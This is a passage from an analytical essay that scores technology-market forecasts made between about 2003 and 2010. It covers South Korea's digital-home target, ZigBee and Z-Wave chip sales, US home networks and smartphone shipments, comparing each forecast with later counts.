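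Three months before the announcement, Park Yong-woo, a researcher at a government policy institute, had urged caution in *Watch the European and Asian Home Networking Markets* (2003). Park noted that optimistic reports were increasing and that some predicted one system would control every electrical product in the home within three or four years. But Park objected that companies were still fighting over standards and that the available networks were not good enough.

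The government nevertheless made the target part of a larger industrial strategy in 2004. The Ministry of Information and Communication's *IT839 Strategy* was named after its eight services, three kinds of infrastructure and nine "growth engines", which were supposed to raise national income to $20,000 a head. Home networks were both a service and a growth engine. The ministry planned to reach 500,000 homes in 2004 and 10 million by 2007, when it expected the industry to produce goods and services worth 14 trillion won a year. To develop the services, it ran a pilot with two groups of companies, led by the phone companies KT and SK Telecom. The first stage covered 1,300 homes.

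### How many homes were digital by 2007?

The closest thing to an official count comes from Lee Sang-hong (2007), in *Home Network Forum*. Lee chaired the forum, an industry body that set standards for home networks. He estimated 1.45 million households in 2005 and 2.14 million in 2006, and forecast 10.45 million in 2010. If the number grew at the same rate in 2007 as in 2006, it reached about 3.2 million. A constant annual growth rate from 2006 to the 2010 forecast gives the same figure.

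The ministry's 10 million was a target rather than a forecast, but it was about three times the likely result. Even under Lee's forecast, the country would reach 10 million about three years late.

His estimates also used a generous definition, which included households whose computers shared an internet connection, or that had remote meter reading, gas and fire alarms, remote control of appliances, or a flat in an "intelligent" building. The ministry's own definition in 2003 was much stricter. It described a home in which a network connected all the information appliances, so that anyone could use digital services at any time, in any place and on any device.

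| What counts as a digital home | Households | Result against the target of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| A broadband connection | 12.2 million in 2005 | Met in 2002, before the ministry announced it |
| Any home network or remote service, including shared internet access | About 3.2 million in 2007 | Missed by a factor of about 3 |
| All information appliances connected and usable from anywhere | No count, but probably very few | Missed by a much larger factor |

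The broadband figures come from the National Computerization Agency, a government body. No one in the ministry proposed counting broadband alone, but the comparison shows that an official could easily have declared success by loosening the definition. There is only anecdotal evidence of how many homes met a strict definition. Automated Home's *Smart Homes a Reality as 30,000 are Planned* quotes a BBC report about a new development of just over 100 smart flats, for which LG supplied the technology. LG said it had agreements to equip about 30,000 homes a year from 2008. At that rate, LG would have needed more than 300 years to equip 10 million homes by itself, though it had competitors.

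Estimates of the market's value varied even more than the household counts. J. S. Kim (2006), in *An Analysis on the Present State of the Market*, surveyed companies for ETRI, a state-funded research institute, and put the market at 1.09 trillion won in 2005. The Journal of Korean Electronics (2007) gave ETRI's estimate for the same year as 6.2 trillion won, nearly six times as much. The larger figure probably covers many more kinds of product. Kim found growth of 53% in a year but concluded that the industry had not yet entered its expected period of rapid growth. Companies were mostly selling equipment, and services made up only 13% of sales.

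### Why take-up was weak

Korean researchers mostly blamed the industry's structure. Lee, Han and Noh (2006), in *A Study on Business Models and Strategic Alliance*, identified five kinds of company in the business and argued that their conflicting business models held back its growth. Han, Lee and Sawng, in *Digital Convergence and Home Network Services in Korea*, later reached a similar conclusion about conflicts among the participants.

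In *Digital Home Industry Trends and Construction Plans* (2003), Kim Hee-yoon, a researcher at KT, described some of these conflicts. Builders with their own internet companies tried to keep outside service providers away from their residents. Appliance makers wanted an intelligent box in each flat, while these builders preferred a central server for the whole block. KT wanted the services to run over its own network. Kim unsurprisingly preferred a solution led by phone companies like his employer, but the ministry shared his complaint that one maker's appliances often did not work with another's.

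*National Home Network Strategy*, a Finnish master's thesis by Markku Kilpinen, supports this account from outside the industry. Kilpinen spent six months in Seoul talking to experts in ministries and companies. He found that the government was strongly committed to the target it had set, but that Korean companies, unlike Japanese ones, had not united behind a single national standard.

Most residents never chose a product, so incompatibility is only part of the explanation. Builders installed home networks in new flats, at first mainly in expensive ones. In a study of how to sell video entry phones in Seoul, Kim and Lee (2009) noted that the final customer in a new building had no choice of equipment, so suppliers had to sell to the construction company. A builder could profit from a system that helped sell the flat, even if the resident never used it.

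Two surveys examined what residents wanted. *Effect of Home Network on Housing Selection* (2007) found that people knew about home networks and were willing to pay extra for them, but preferred different services and disliked having to accept the builder's whole package. *An Empirical Study on Characteristics of Homenetwork Affecting the Perceived Value* (2007) identified low awareness of the networks' usefulness as a main reason the industry developed slowly. These findings are compatible because people can know what a home network is without seeing much use for it. The willingness to pay is the weaker evidence, as it was in A.T. Kearney's survey about paying by phone.

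By 2005 the government's target of putting home networks in 60% of households by 2007 already looked doubtful. Moon Kyeong-deok reported in *Home Network Technology and Industry* that many analysts expected home networks to start spreading in earnest only from 2007.

### The manufacturers' alliance and the living-room PC

Manufacturers elsewhere were also trying to agree on standards. In 2003 Intel, Microsoft, Sony, Nokia, Samsung and others formed the Digital Home Working Group, which became the Digital Living Network Alliance (DLNA) in 2004. According to Silicon Republic's *Forrester* (2004), the members believed that hardware makers would have to work with software developers and with service and content providers. Their aim was narrower than South Korea's. They mainly wanted music, photographs and films stored on one company's device to play on another's, and they left locks, heating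 and lights to others.

The alliance achieved more than Simpay. Its members agreed on technical guidelines and sold many televisions, computers and game consoles that followed them. But they had designed the system for files kept at home. Once people could stream music and films over the internet, they had less need to move files between devices, and the alliance dissolved in 2017.

Its members also disagreed about which device should be at the centre of the home. Microsoft and Intel favoured the personal computer. In 2002 Microsoft released Windows XP Media Center Edition, which let people watch and record television, play music and look at photographs using a remote control. Intel followed in 2006 with Viiv, a brand for home entertainment computers. The Korean ministry noted in 2003 that Sony was concentrating instead on a video recorder that would connect digital television, DVDs and the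 internet.

The bet on the PC had no published number or date, so it has no error factor, but it clearly failed. Most households connected their televisions to the internet through the set itself, a game console or a small streaming box, which were cheaper than a second computer and needed less upkeep. Microsoft left Media Center out of Windows 10 in 2015.

### Forrester's forecast of home networks

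Forrester, which had been sceptical about mobile payments in 2001, was also sceptical about the digital home. In April 2004 it estimated that only 2.1 million households in the United States, about 2% of the total, and 2 million in Western Europe were using digital home applications. "We're not there yet – not even close," its research director Chris Charron told Silicon Republic. He advised anyone who imagined people controlling lights and security over a home network to "leave those ideas to your imagination for now".

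Charron still expected the digital home to develop, starting with networks, followed by the applications and content that would run on them, and finally by changes in how businesses and consumers behaved. He gave no date for the later stages, but Forrester forecast that 37 million US households would have a home network within four years, or by 2008.

The best available check is an estimate from Parks Associates, a home-technology research firm. Early in 2008, Kurt Scherf's *Networks in the Home* charted the number of US households with a data network from 2006 to 2010, on a scale that ended at 40 million. If the number rose each year, it was below 40 million in 2008, so Forrester's error factor was at least 0.9. The scale also suggests a total of between 30 and 40 million in 2010. The 2008 figure may therefore have been between 25 and 35 million, giving an error factor of about 1.1 to 1.5.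 This is a rough inference from another firm's projection, but even an error factor of 1.5 is much smaller than those of the early mobile payment forecasts.

Forrester had an easier task here because a household with two computers and one broadband line had an obvious reason to buy a network, and could do so without waiting for appliance makers, builders or banks to agree. The buyers were still unusually rich. SecurityInfoWatch's *Home networks migrate to high income households* (2008) reported a study by the research firm MultiMedia Intelligence, which found that four in ten of the home networks installed in the United States in 2007 were in upper-class homes. Most of these networks connected computers to the internet and to one another, and few could be used to control lights.

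## 2004 to 2008: market forecasts for home automation

Lights, locks and heating needed a different kind of network than computers did. It had to carry only a few bytes at a time, but its radios had to run for years on a battery and be cheap enough to put in a light switch. Manufacturers backed two new radio standards for this, ZigBee and Z-Wave. Between 2003 and 2005, research firms forecast that sales would grow from almost nothing to tens or hundreds of millions of units a year.

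### What was on sale

For thirty years, people who wanted an automated home had two main choices, according to March 2008 findings from the New York research firm ABI Research, reported in Security Today's *Study*. Rich homeowners could hire a specialist to install a system from a company such as AMX or Crestron, for an average of $60,000 to $70,000. Enthusiasts could buy X10, a cheap technology from the 1970s that sent commands over a house's existing electrical wiring. The owner plugged a lamp into an X10 module, plugged the module into a socket, and switched the lamp on or off from a controller in another room. Electrical noise from other appliances could drown out the signals, and the basic modules did not confirm that a command had arrived. ABI thought the price of the custom systems and the unreliability of X10 had kept the market small.

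By 2008 companies such as Control4 were charging $10,000 to $15,000 for wireless systems that resembled custom installations. Phone and broadband companies were beginning to offer cameras, sensors and remote control for a monthly fee.

### How ZigBee and Z-Wave work

ZigBee is an open standard that any chip maker can use. It runs on top of IEEE 802.15.4, a standard that specifies the radio. Other companies run their own software on the same radio, so a count of 802.15.4 chips includes many that don't use ZigBee. Z-Wave belonged to Zensys, a Danish company that was the only maker of Z-Wave chips.

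Both standards use a mesh network, in which devices pass on one another's messages. According to *Communication Technologies for Smart Grid* (2021), a ZigBee mesh has a coordinator that sets up the network, routers that relay messages, and end devices, such as battery-powered sensors, that usually handle only their own. If a thermostat in the attic is too far from the control panel in the hall, its message can travel through a light switch on the landing and then another on the stairs. If someone removes the switch on the landing, the network looks for another route. Relaying matters because walls weaken the signal. *The Internet of Things* (2019) puts Z-Wave's average indoor range at only about 10 metres.

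Forecasters expected mesh networks to cut costs. Installers did not have to open walls to lay cable, so companies could sell to existing homes as well as new ones. Short hops needed little power, and TWICE reported that a door sensor could run for up to seven years on two AA batteries. Each additional switch extended the network's reach, so a large house did not need a powerful central transmitter. Chris Taylor of Strategy Analytics, a research firm in Boston, said that competition between ZigBee, Z-Wave and similar systems would lower chip prices and so speed up adoption.

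### The forecasts

West Technology Research Solutions (WTRS), a small Californian firm that covered only new technologies, made the boldest forecast. In July 2003 it expected chip makers to ship more than 46 million ZigBee chips a year for home automation alone by 2006, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Study* (2003). Seven months later it said these shipments could exceed 339 million a year by 2008, as RCR Wireless News' *ZigBee to be key player in home automation market* (2004) reported. Between the two forecasts, Kirsten West, a principal at the firm, doubled the number of chips she expected to be common in a house from 50 to 100.

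ABI's forecast of August 2004 covered all uses of ZigBee. The firm expected shipments of about 1 million devices in 2005 and more than 80 million by the end of 2006, which TWICE described as its "moderate" forecast. ABI expected industry to buy first and homes to follow about a year later. According to RCR Wireless News' *ZigBee shipments to hit 80M by 2006* (2004), ABI predicted such rapid growth because an extension to the radio standard would make products more compatible and chip makers would turn to the huge markets of Asia.

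In-Stat, a research firm in Arizona, published a conservative and an aggressive forecast but announced numbers only for the aggressive one. According to Microwave Journal, the aggressive forecast in 2004 was that annual shipments of 802.15.4 chips would pass 150 million in 2008. By June 2005, In-Stat had moved that date to 2009. The RF Globalnet headline *802.15.4 Market Could Grow 200% By 2009* (2005) badly understated the forecast, which was for growth of 200% a year, enough to multiply the market by 243 in five years.

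Strategy Analytics was vaguer and more cautious. In August 2005 it forecast that the market for mesh chips, including ZigBee and Z-Wave, would reach "tens of millions of units per year by 2008", according to RF Globalnet's *ZigBee And Z-Wave Square Off In Wireless Residential Control Market* (2005).

Early in 2004 ABI expected sales of home gateways, the boxes that link a home's devices to each other and to the internet, to rise from a little over 200,000 in 2003 to almost 20 million in 2008. It expected sales of networked home-control products to grow much more slowly, from $385 million to $890 million, or about 18% a year. In-Stat predicted home automation revenue of $5.3 billion by 2007. InternetNews' *2006*, which called 2006 the year of home controls, repeated that figure.

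### How many chips the makers sold

No official body counted the chips, but several research firms estimated shipments, partly by interviewing the chipmakers. The table covers 802.15.4 chips for all uses, except for the 2005 figure, which covers only ZigBee.

| Year | Chips shipped | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | About 0.5 million | ON World |
| 2005 | Over 2 million | ZigBee Alliance, the standard's industry body |
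| 2006 | 5 million | In-Stat |
| 2007 | 7 million | In-Stat and ON World |
| 2008 | Nearly 15 million | ABI |
| 2009 | Just over 10 million, or 20 million | ABI, or IMS Research |
| 2011 | Over 45 million | ABI |
| 2014 | 206 million | ABI |

The 2004 figure is calculated from ON World's finding, reported in Fierce Sensors' *Exponential Growth for 802.15.4 and ZigBee in 2007*, that sales had risen 1,400% in three years. The firms' counts for 2009 differed by a factor of two. According to Microwave Journal, ABI reported that sales fell by almost 30% because the recession had halted many trials. IMS Research's *Over 20 million 802.15.4 chips sold in 2009* (2010) argued that other firms often missed the many small orders for chips running companies' own software. Both counts are low enough to show that the forecasts were too high.

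| Forecast | Year | Units forecast | Units counted | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTRS, July 2003, ZigBee in homes | 2006 | 46 million | 5 million, all uses | at least 9 |
| ABI, August 2004, all ZigBee | 2006 | 80 million | 5 million | at least 16 |
| WTRS, February 2004, ZigBee in homes | 2008 | 339 million | 15 million, all uses | at least 22 |
| In-Stat, 2004, aggressive case | 2008 | 150 million | 15 million | about 10 |
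| In-Stat, June 2005, aggressive case | 2009 | 150 million | 10 to 20 million | about 7 to 15 |
| Strategy Analytics, August 2005, mesh chips | 2008 | at least 20 million | 6 to 16 million | at least 1.3 to 3 |

ABI did better with its forecast of 1 million devices for 2005, which may have been about right. The ZigBee Alliance's figure was 2 million chips, but manufacturers buy chips months before they sell the finished products. ABI wrongly expected 80 million devices in 2006. In 2012 it expected that year's 802.15.4 shipments to exceed 80 million, so its forecast for 2006 was about six years too early.

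In-Stat's aggressive case was several times too high by any count. Such a case should be too high most of the time, so some error is excusable, but it should still be achievable. The market passed 150 million in 2013 or 2014, five or six years after the first date In-Stat gave.

Strategy Analytics came closest, but its score is uncertain because it depends on what counts as "mesh". Adding roughly a million Z-Wave chips to ABI's count for 2008 gives 16 million. But ABI also found that point-to-point links and proprietary systems made up 65% of the 802.15.4 market that year, according to Water Online's *802.15.4 Chipset Market To Approach $155M In 2014, Says ABI Research* (2009). Excluding those leaves about 6 million.

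### Who bought the chips

Most of these chips went to uses other than home automation. In 2006 In-Stat named control systems for commercial buildings as the largest use. In 2008 ON World found that the biggest markets for the radio were simple links, including those in scoreboards and audience voting handsets, which often needed no mesh.

Electricity companies then became the main customers. The American firm Ember had designed its ZigBee chips for consumer electronics, but they sold slowly until utilities began installing smart meters, which report a household's electricity use by radio. Greentech Media's *Ten Million Zigbee Smart Grid ICs Shipped by Ember* quoted Ember's marketing director as saying that the first ten million chips had taken ten years and the next ten million would take one. It also reported that the ZigBee chips in thousands of these meters had not yet been switched on,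 so a household could have a ZigBee device without having chosen or used it.

Home entertainment overtook meters as a use of ZigBee in 2012, according to ABI Research's *Service Providers Will Help Drive ZigBee Enabled Device Shipments*. Cable companies were putting ZigBee in set-top boxes and remote controls, which, unlike infrared remotes, do not have to be pointed at the box. In January 2008, In-Stat had wrongly expected little use of ZigBee in consumer electronics because of competing technologies, according to RF Globalnet's *Evolving ZigBee's Potential Still Unclear* (2008).

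ABI Research's *ZigBee's 2012 Market Share Lead in Home Automation to be Surpassed* gives the best count for home automation itself. It put shipments of ZigBee home automation nodes at 4.5 million in 2012, roughly one in twenty of the 802.15.4 chips ABI expected that year. By this count, WTRS's error was larger. If home sales were no higher in 2008 than in 2012, its forecast of 339 million was at least 75 times too high.

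Sales of Z-Wave chips confirm how small the household market was, because companies used the technology almost entirely in homes. At the end of 2008 Zensys was shipping just over a million chips a year, according to RF Globalnet (2008), and its technology was in more household products than any competitor's. Taylor had said in 2005 that Z-Wave's simplicity let Zensys reach the market well before ZigBee and sign up leading makers such as Honeywell and Danfoss. *Debunking Wireless Sensor Networks Myths* (Martinez, Cano and Vilajosana, 2020) later argued that mesh networks in general were expensive to deploy because researchers had designed them for thousands of devices, which made them complex. Z-Wave could address only 232 devices, compared with ZigBee's 65,536, but few homes needed even 232.

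### Gateways, systems and revenue

ABI's forecast of almost 20 million units in 2008 is hard to judge because reports differed on what the units were. TWICE described them as gateways, while LinuxDevices' *ABI* (2004) described them as networked home-control devices of any kind.

If any box that shares a broadband connection counts as a gateway, the world total easily passed 20 million. Manufacturers shipped 9.05 million in the last quarter of 2009 alone, according to Digital TV News' *Residential Gateways Outperform Cable, DSL and Broadband Routers* (2010). But ABI almost certainly used a narrower definition, because its starting figure for 2003 was only a little over 200,000, while a rival forecast in Network Computing put broadband gateways at just under 5 million in 2004.

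A gateway that controls lights, locks or heating is closer to what ABI described. ABI Research's *1.5 Million Home Automation Systems Installed in the US This Year* gave a total of 1.5 million for 2012, almost double that of 2011. If each system had one gateway and ABI's forecast was for the United States, as the title of its study suggests, the forecast was too high by a factor of at least 13. At the time, ABI expected just over 8 million systems in 2017, less than half the number it had once forecast for 2008.

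The forecast was much less wrong if LinuxDevices interpreted it correctly. ABI's 2013 growth forecast implies that companies shipped about 11 million home automation devices of all kinds worldwide in 2012, so a forecast of 20 million for 2008 would have been at least 1.8 times the actual number. There were at least 1.5 million new systems in 2012, which gives a rough average of at most seven devices per system, while West had expected 100 chips per house.

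Revenue forecasts were closer. In-Stat forecast $5.3 billion for 2007, while Parks Associates estimated United States revenue at $3.5 billion, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Research Firm* (2007), an error factor of 1.5. The Consumer Electronics Association's 2008 estimates in TWICE, which used narrower categories, imply American sales of whole-house, lighting and climate controls of about $1.4 billion in 2007, an error factor of nearly 4. InternetNews did not say whether In-Stat's forecast was for one country or the world. The forecast was probably too high in either case, because ABI put worldwide home automation revenue at only $4.5 billion in 2010.

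ABI's forecast of $890 million for networked home control in 2008 was even closer. Parks Associates' *Wireless and Powerline Controls Market to exceed $3 billion in revenues* estimated that Americans would spend $740 million that year on controls that used radio or household wiring, which gives ABI's forecast an error factor of 1.2. The two categories do not match exactly, because Parks included advanced remote controls and left out systems with their own cables. The error factor would be about 2.5 against the trade association's figure of $350 million, which covered only whole-house control systems.

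### What Americans knew about home automation

In September 2009, ABI Research surveyed 1,001 Americans. Nearly half did not know what home automation was, and another 43% understood the idea but had no system (ABI Research, 2010). That leaves about one in ten who might have had one. This share seems high, because Americans installed 1.5 million systems in the best year up to 2012, so some respondents may have been thinking of a programmable thermostat or an old X10 kit.

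ABI's Sam Lucero concluded that a major obstacle was "simply lack of awareness", along with expense and a perceived lack of need. In January 2007, Parks had also blamed a lack of consumer awareness rather than of technical capability. This explanation suited the industry, because advertising can raise awareness. But companies had been selling X10 for three decades, and people usually hear about a useful product from neighbours who own one, so low awareness may have been as much a result of low sales as a cause. Lack of awareness also doesn't easily explain why the 43% who knew what home automation was had still not bought it.

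The recession and the collapse in American house building weakened the market further. The trade association estimated that sales of whole-house control systems fell 18% in 2008, because installers depended on new homes. But ABI had forecast 80 million ZigBee devices by the end of 2006, before the recession began, so the recession cannot explain why that forecast failed.

### A take-off that kept moving

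In 2004 In-Stat called 2006 the year "when ZigBee really flies", but warned in the same announcement that such launches take longer than expected. In June 2004 ABI thought home automation was nearly ready for upper middle-class households, according to LinuxDevices. ABI said in March 2008 that new technology was opening up a mainstream market. In April 2010 it said the market was approaching an "inflection point" beyond which growth would speed up, and forecast revenue of $11.8 billion in 2015. Sixteen months later it forecast the same revenue for 2016, according to *Home automation on the rise* (Gelinas, 2011). West, who had forecast 339 million chips for 2008, announced in WTRS (2015) that "home automation as a dominant sector is finally growing."

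Each new chip forecast likewise started from a low count and rose to a very high one several years ahead.

| Forecast | Latest count | Units forecast | Later figure | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Stat, January 2008 | 5 million in 2006 | 120 million in 2011 | over 45 million | about 2.7 |
| In-Stat, January 2009 | 7 million in 2007 | 292 million in 2012 | over 80 million, expected during the year | about 3.6 |
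| ABI, April 2009 | 15 million in 2008 | 499 million in 2014 | 206 million | 2.4 |

These errors are much smaller than those of 2003 to 2005, even though ABI was now forecasting almost six years ahead instead of two. The forecasters improved partly because utilities were by then placing large orders, so they could count on customers who had already decided to buy. In January 2009, the ZigBee Alliance's *ZigBee to Give More People Control of Their World in 2009* (2009) reported that North American utilities had 25.3 million ZigBee meters under way, several times as many as all the 802.15.4 chips sold in 2007. Forecasters still overrated meters outside the United States. In MacTech's *802.15.4-enabled device market set to grow 5X from 2012 to 2018* (2013), ABI's Peter Cooney admitted that smart meters and other markets that had looked like "sure-fire bets" had fallen short of expectations.

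### What the forecasters could have known

When ABI made its forecast in August 2004, it had no ZigBee sales to work from. The ZigBee Alliance did not approve the first version of the standard until that December, and expected the first certified products in 2006. ABI could have seen at the time that its forecast would be hard to meet, because manufacturers would have to design, test and sell 80 million devices within two years, starting from an unfinished standard.

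Cost was another warning. ON World estimated that the parts for one of these radios cost $12 in 2007 and would cost $3 by 2011. At the 2007 price, West's 100 chips would have added $1,200 to the cost of a house, not counting the switches, locks and thermostats that contained them.

By early 2006, forecasters could see that chip shipments had grown from about half a million in 2004 to 2 million in 2005. Another fourfold rise would have brought shipments to 8 million in 2006, but In-Stat later counted 5 million. That count was within In-Stat's estimate during the year, which Microwave Journal reported as 4.5 million to 10.5 million.

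Sales figures were a much worse guide over longer periods. If shipments had kept quadrupling from 2005, they would have reached 512 million in 2009, more than three times In-Stat's aggressive case. Extending the trend would have produced a worse forecast than In-Stat's, because it is hard to predict a market's size four years ahead from two years of growth on a tiny base.

Forecasts for older products had better evidence behind them, because people had been buying custom systems and X10 kits for decades. ABI used sales of existing equipment when it forecast 18% annual growth in networked home control. In the same study, it expected the do-it-yourself part of that market to grow only from about $70 million in 2003 to $100 million in 2008, which gave little reason to expect rapid adoption of wireless switches. Six months later, the firm forecast 80 million ZigBee devices, at least 16 times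 the actual number, whereas its revenue forecast was 1.2 to 2.5 times the actual figure.

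## 2004 to 2008: would the phone absorb other devices?

Smartphone sales were easier to forecast than sales of wireless light switches, because millions of people were already buying smartphones. In 2005 manufacturers shipped 57 million phones that could do some of the work of an organiser or a computer. Research firms forecast how quickly that number would grow. Two well-known marketing consultants argued that people would keep carrying separate devices. When Apple announced the iPhone in January 2007, many executives, professors and columnists predicted its success or failure.

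### IDC's forecast for 2006 to 2010

IDC called these phones "converged mobile devices" and defined them as mobile phones with a high-level operating system, such as BlackBerry, Linux, Palm, Symbian or Windows Mobile, according to TMCnet's *Converged Mobile Device Shipments Hit New High, IDC Says* (2006). A phone with a camera and a music player but only simple built-in software did not count.

In 2006, IDC forecast that shipments would rise from 57 million in 2005 to 231 million in 2010, or about 32% a year. The forecast appears in the US Department of Justice's *Delivering Personal Broadband And The Mobile Internet*, which describes a presentation slide.

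IDC later counted 80.5 million converged mobile devices for 2006, according to Palm Infocenter's *Converged Mobile Device Market Grows 42% in 2006*, and 151.4 million for 2008. Marketing Dive's *Mobility is not recession-proof* put the 2008 figure 22.5% above the previous year's, which implies about 124 million for 2007. IDC's *Android Rises, Symbian^3 and Windows Phone 7 Launch* reported 173.5 million for 2009 and 302.6 million for 2010.

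IDC was scoring itself, so other firms' counts are a useful check. Canalys, a British research firm, counted 64.1 million smartphones in 2006, according to Silicon Republic, plus 7.5 million "wireless handhelds", which IDC's definition probably also covered. For 2007, Canalys counted 115 million of the two combined, according to Palm Infocenter's *Smartphones Showed Strong Growth in 2007*. Gartner estimated that smartphone sales rose 13.9% to 139.3 million in 2008, according to Palm Infocenter's *Worldwide Smartphone Sales Grew 3.7% Last Quarter*. That implies sales of about 122 million in 2007.

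| Year | IDC's 2006 forecast | IDC's count | Error factor | Other counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 87 million | 80.5 million | 1.08 | 72 million (Canalys) |
| 2007 | 119 million | about 124 million | 0.96 | 115 million (Canalys), 122 million (Gartner) |
| 2008 | 155 million | 151.4 million | 1.02 | 139 million (Gartner) |
| 2009 | 187 million | 173.5 million | 1.08 | |
| 2010 | 231 million | 302.6 million | 0.76 | |

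The forecast was within 8% of IDC's own count for four years. Against the other firms' counts, it was off by a factor of 1.2 for 2006 and 1.1 for 2008, which is still far better than any forecast of mobile payments or ZigBee chips from those years. The forecast for 2010 was much too low, but the market was growing so fast that it reached 231 million only about six months earlier than forecast.

IDC's forecast for 2009 was partly lucky. The operating systems listed under its chart did not include Apple's, because the iPhone did not yet exist. Apple shipped 25.1 million iPhones in 2009, and without them the total would have been 148 million and the error factor 1.26. Some of those buyers would have bought a Nokia or a BlackBerry instead, so the iPhone helped IDC's forecast by less than these figures suggest.

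### Other forecasts of smartphones and organisers

Some forecasts from about 2004 were nearly as good, although they survive only second-hand in *More Forecasts*, a page of lecture notes from the University of North Dakota. Ovum, a British research firm, estimated that 10 million smartphones had been sold in 2003 and expected 130 million in 2007, which was 5% to 13% above the counts for that year. ABI Research expected 150 million by 2008, which was almost exactly right. In-Stat's aggressive forecast for 802.15.4 chips, made in the same year as ABI's, was also 150 million in 2008, but that was about ten times too high.

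IDC's forecast in the same notes was for 30 million devices in 2004 and growth of 86% a year through 2007. It is harder to score because the starting point for that growth is unclear. If growth started from the 30 million, IDC expected 193 million devices in 2007, about 1.6 times the actual number. If it started from an earlier, smaller base, the forecast was closer.

ABI did worse with a forecast only ten months ahead. In February 2006, ABI Research (2006) predicted that 123 million smartphones would ship that year, nearly 15% of all mobile phones. Its analyst Philip Solis expected growth from mobile email, falling prices, a wider choice of models, smaller phones with longer battery life, and Wi-Fi. These reasons were sensible, and several of the changes were already visible in shops, where 39% more models were on sale in 2005 than in 2004.

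ABI did not define "smartphone" in its announcement, but it probably meant much the same thing as IDC. ABI discussed Symbian, Linux, Windows Mobile and Palm, all of which IDC counted. It also said that shipments would "more than double" to 123 million, so its figure for 2005 must have been below 62 million, which is consistent with IDC's 56.7 million. Canalys's 39.4 million fits less well, because 123 million would have been more than triple that. On IDC's count, ABI's forecast was too high by a factor of 1.5. The market reached 123 million in 2007, a year late.

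The largest error was in a forecast for a separate device, the pen-operated organiser. In 2003 the research firm eTForecasts expected sales to grow from 12.1 million in 2001 to 17.6 million in 2008, according to the same lecture notes, although it had noticed that phones with organiser functions were selling well in Europe. IDC counted 5.5 million organisers without a phone in 2006 and 3 million in 2007, Silicon Republic reported. Unless sales recovered in 2008, the forecast was at least six times too high. A recovery is very unlikely, because sales in the last quarter of 2007 were less than half those of a year earlier. IDC's Ramon Llamas attributed the fall to buyers moving to smartphones, which could do an organiser's job and also make calls.

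### The boom that IDC underestimated

In March 2010 IDC forecast that smartphone shipments would grow 30.7% that year. By September it had raised its forecast to 55.4%, for a total of 269.6 million phones, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *IDC* (2010). Shipments actually grew 74.4%.

The March forecast works out at about 227 million phones, slightly fewer than the 231 million IDC had forecast four years earlier. IDC's forecast had not improved, even though it had four more years of data and had seen the iPhone and Google's Android go on sale. Perhaps IDC gave too much weight to 2009, when shipments grew only about 15% during the recession.

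IDC kept making this mistake. In September 2010 it expected smartphone growth of 24.5% in 2011, slowing to 13.6% by 2014. Depending on how quickly growth slowed in between, that implies between 490 and 590 million smartphones in 2014. *Trends on Tuesday* (2015), a US government blog post, gives IDC's count for that year as 1.3 billion, so the forecast was between 0.38 and 0.45 times the count. By June 2011 IDC was much more optimistic, expecting 982 million smartphones in 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smartphone market up 55% in 2011* (2011). Manufacturers passed that number in 2013, two years early.

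IDC was even further off about whose phones people would buy. In September 2010 it expected Nokia's Symbian to lead in 2014 with 32.9% of smartphones, ahead of Android (24.6%), BlackBerry (17.3%), Apple (10.9%) and Windows (9.8%). By the end of 2015 Android had 80%, Apple 18% and Windows 1%, according to *iPhone 10th Anniversary* (Pressman, 2017). Symbian and BlackBerry, which IDC had expected to hold about half the market together, shared the remaining 1% or so with everyone else. Another research firm, IHS iSuppli, predicted in January 2012 that Windows would be second in 2015.

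Total sales are usually easier to forecast than market shares. If customers unexpectedly switch from one maker to another, the errors in the two makers' sales forecasts cancel in the total, but the forecasts of both market shares will be wrong.

### The argument that devices would stay separate

Al and Laura Ries, a father and daughter who ran a marketing firm in Atlanta, thought the idea of convergence was a mistake. They argued this in a book, *The Origin of Brands*, and in articles. Ries' *The convergence bubble* (2005) stated, "Technologies don't converge. They diverge." It listed what the phones at that January's Consumer Electronics Show could do, or would soon do: send email, browse the web, take pictures, play music and games, show television, keep appointments, pay bills, open the garage, turn on the lights, check blood sugar and hold video conferences. The article predicted that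 none of this would catch on, and compared such a phone to a Swiss Army knife, which most owners leave in a drawer.

The Rieses based their theory on Darwin's explanation of how one species branches into several, and argued that product categories do the same. Knowledge at Wharton found this framework hard to disagree with in its review of the book. But the analogy is weak where the argument depends on it, because species that have separated can seldom interbreed, whereas an engineer can put a camera in a phone whenever the parts are small and cheap enough.

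They also argued from the history of computing. The personal computer had not merged with the printer, and both had split into several types. Microsoft bought WebTV, which put the internet on a television, for $425 million. It then had about a million subscribers, compared with more than 100 million television sets in use. The article was right to be just as dismissive of Microsoft's Media Center computers.

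Its main evidence, however, was a list of strong brands that had each started as one part of the personal computer, such as Intel's processors, Microsoft's Windows, the Lotus spreadsheet and Quicken. These brands show that a company can do well by supplying one component, but not that people want separate devices, because customers used all four in one multipurpose machine. Palm's organisers and the BlackBerry were better examples, but by 2005 Palm was selling phones and IDC was counting BlackBerries as converged devices.

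On engineering grounds, the theory claimed that combined devices are compromises. Laura Ries wrote in *iPhone predictions* (2007) that they were generally larger, harder to use and more expensive than the originals, with poorer battery life. This fairly described many smartphones at the time, but it was likely to become less true each year. ABI had already reported in 2006 that smartphones were shrinking and using less power.

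The main question was what people would give up for convenience. The Rieses thought that most would choose the better device, just as most people buy separate shampoo and conditioner. But unlike shampoo, people have to carry these devices with them. They could take more pictures with a phone than with a better camera, because they had the phone with them when there was something to photograph. Pressman quotes the technology blogger John Gruber making this point about the iPhone in 2010.

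From these premises, Laura Ries predicted in April 2007, two months before the iPhone went on sale, that the phone, the email device and the music player would each develop in a different direction. She expected brisk early iPhone sales but said the iPhone would "not be a long-term success". She invited readers to check after it had been on the market for a year, and promised to buy the marketing writer Seth Godin an iPhone if she was wrong. Godin had predicted sales of 2 million in 2007, and Apple sold about 3.7 million that year.

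### Could the theory have been refuted?

In July 2008 Ries reprinted her predictions in *iPhone 3G* (2008) and admitted that sales had been better than she expected, which she put down to weak competition. But she also reclassified the product. She wrote that the original iPhone was "pure convergence", while the new model, which added satellite navigation and a faster connection, was "in fact divergence". She argued that these additions made it a new kind of device, which she called a "mobi-phone".

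The new iPhone did everything the original did and could also serve as a satellite navigation unit, which many drivers were then buying as a separate device. It was therefore more convergent than the original, both in the ordinary sense of the word and in the sense she had used in 2007.

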